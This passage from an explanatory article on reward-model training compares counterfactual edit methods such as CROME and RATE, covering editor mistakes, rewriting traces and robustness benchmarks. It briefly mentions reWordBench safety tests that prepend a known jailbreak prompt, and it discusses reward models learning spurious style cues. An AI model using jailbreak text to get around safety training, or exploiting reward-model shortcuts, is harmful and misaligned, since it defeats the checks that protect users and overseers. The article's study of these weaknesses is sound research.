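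In another comparison, the researchers also trained the model to prefer the edited answers over the rejected ones. This lowered the average over three benchmarks from 74.9% to 74.4%, or to 73.8% when these pairs had more weight. The differences are small, but they suggest that imperfect edits do less harm when used for diagnosis than for training.

### When the editor makes a mistake

If a language model writes an edit and the label comes from the instructions it was given, any mistake in the edit goes into the training data. In CROME's global warming example, the edit that should only have made the answer less concise also made it contradict itself, with one sentence stating that cleared land reflects less sunlight and the next that it reflects more. This edit passed the automatic check. The "worse" label is still right, but the pair no longer isolates conciseness. Similarly, the edits meant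 to improve clarity and completeness both added the same sentence about gases trapping heat.

In the length study, one of the supposedly worse answers looks better than the original. The original is about a musician's albums, and the edited version adds the names of hit songs from two of them. Kim and colleagues' rule requires the reward model to prefer the less informative original.

Their filter was unlikely to catch such cases. It was a classifier trained to recognise whether an edit had preserved the content, but its training labels were the instructions given to GPT-4o-mini. It therefore learned what each type of edit usually looks like, including the usual mistakes, and removed only about 1% of the edits.

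A better editor helps. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini with Gemma-3-27B, a smaller open model, CROME kept only about 60% of its gains over ordinary training. Accuracy fell from 87.8% to 85.2% on RewardBench and from 73.1% to 67.9% on reWordBench.

### Traces of rewriting

Even when a language model makes a requested edit correctly, it may also make the text more formal or remove its HTML tags. If the edited version always loses, a reward model can learn to recognise the editor's style, as happened with POVID's inserted errors. The pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues and the same-length edits of Kim and colleagues both have this weakness. CROME is less vulnerable because Gemini's rewrites win when they improve a rejected answer and lose when they degrade a preferred one. The two cases are about equally common before filtering.

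RATE, Reber and colleagues' protocol for measuring a reward model's biases, deals with these traces by rewriting twice. Bharadwaj and colleagues used it to build their test pairs. In their jargon test, GPT-4o first adds jargon to an answer, then rewrites the result to remove it. The reward model compares these two rewrites, without the original answer. Because GPT-4o wrote both, its general style should largely cancel out.

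Suppose jargon raises a score by 0.3 and GPT-4o's polish raises it by 0.5. Comparing the first rewrite with the original answer would give 0.8, which overstates the effect of jargon. Comparing the two rewrites gives 0.3, provided the second adds no more polish. If it adds another 0.1, the estimate falls to 0.2. The second rewrite also can't restore a detail that the first one lost.

Both responses in each test pair contain GPT-4o's writing, so the drops in preference for jargon and vagueness can't come simply from recognising that writing. But in the training pairs only the rejected response contains it, so the reward models may also have learned to penalise GPT-4o's style, which this test would not reveal.

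Double rewriting could also supply training data. One version of CROME's content-matched ties is similar. A language model degrades an answer and then repairs it, and the original and repaired answers are labelled a tie. This label raises the loss for a reward model that penalises traces of rewriting.

### Changes that nobody edited

Joshi and He found that training on one type of human edit often failed to help with others. CROME's wide range of attributes should reduce this problem, and the side-by-side model did beat RRM on 21 of the 23 changes in reWordBench. The largest gains, 28 to 51 points, were on safety questions preceded by a known "jailbreak" prompt, which is text designed to get around a model's safety training.

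On one change, however, it did 31.1 points worse than RRM. This change appends the wrong program to the correct answer and the right program to the incorrect answer. The added code never runs, because each function has already returned. A reward model therefore has to follow the order in which the code runs, and edits to attributes such as clarity or completeness do little to teach this.

The version that scores one answer at a time did not have this problem with added code, but it beat RRM on only 15 of the 23 changes. Its worst result, 18.9 points below RRM, was on a test that inserts the comment "# bad" into code without changing what the code does.
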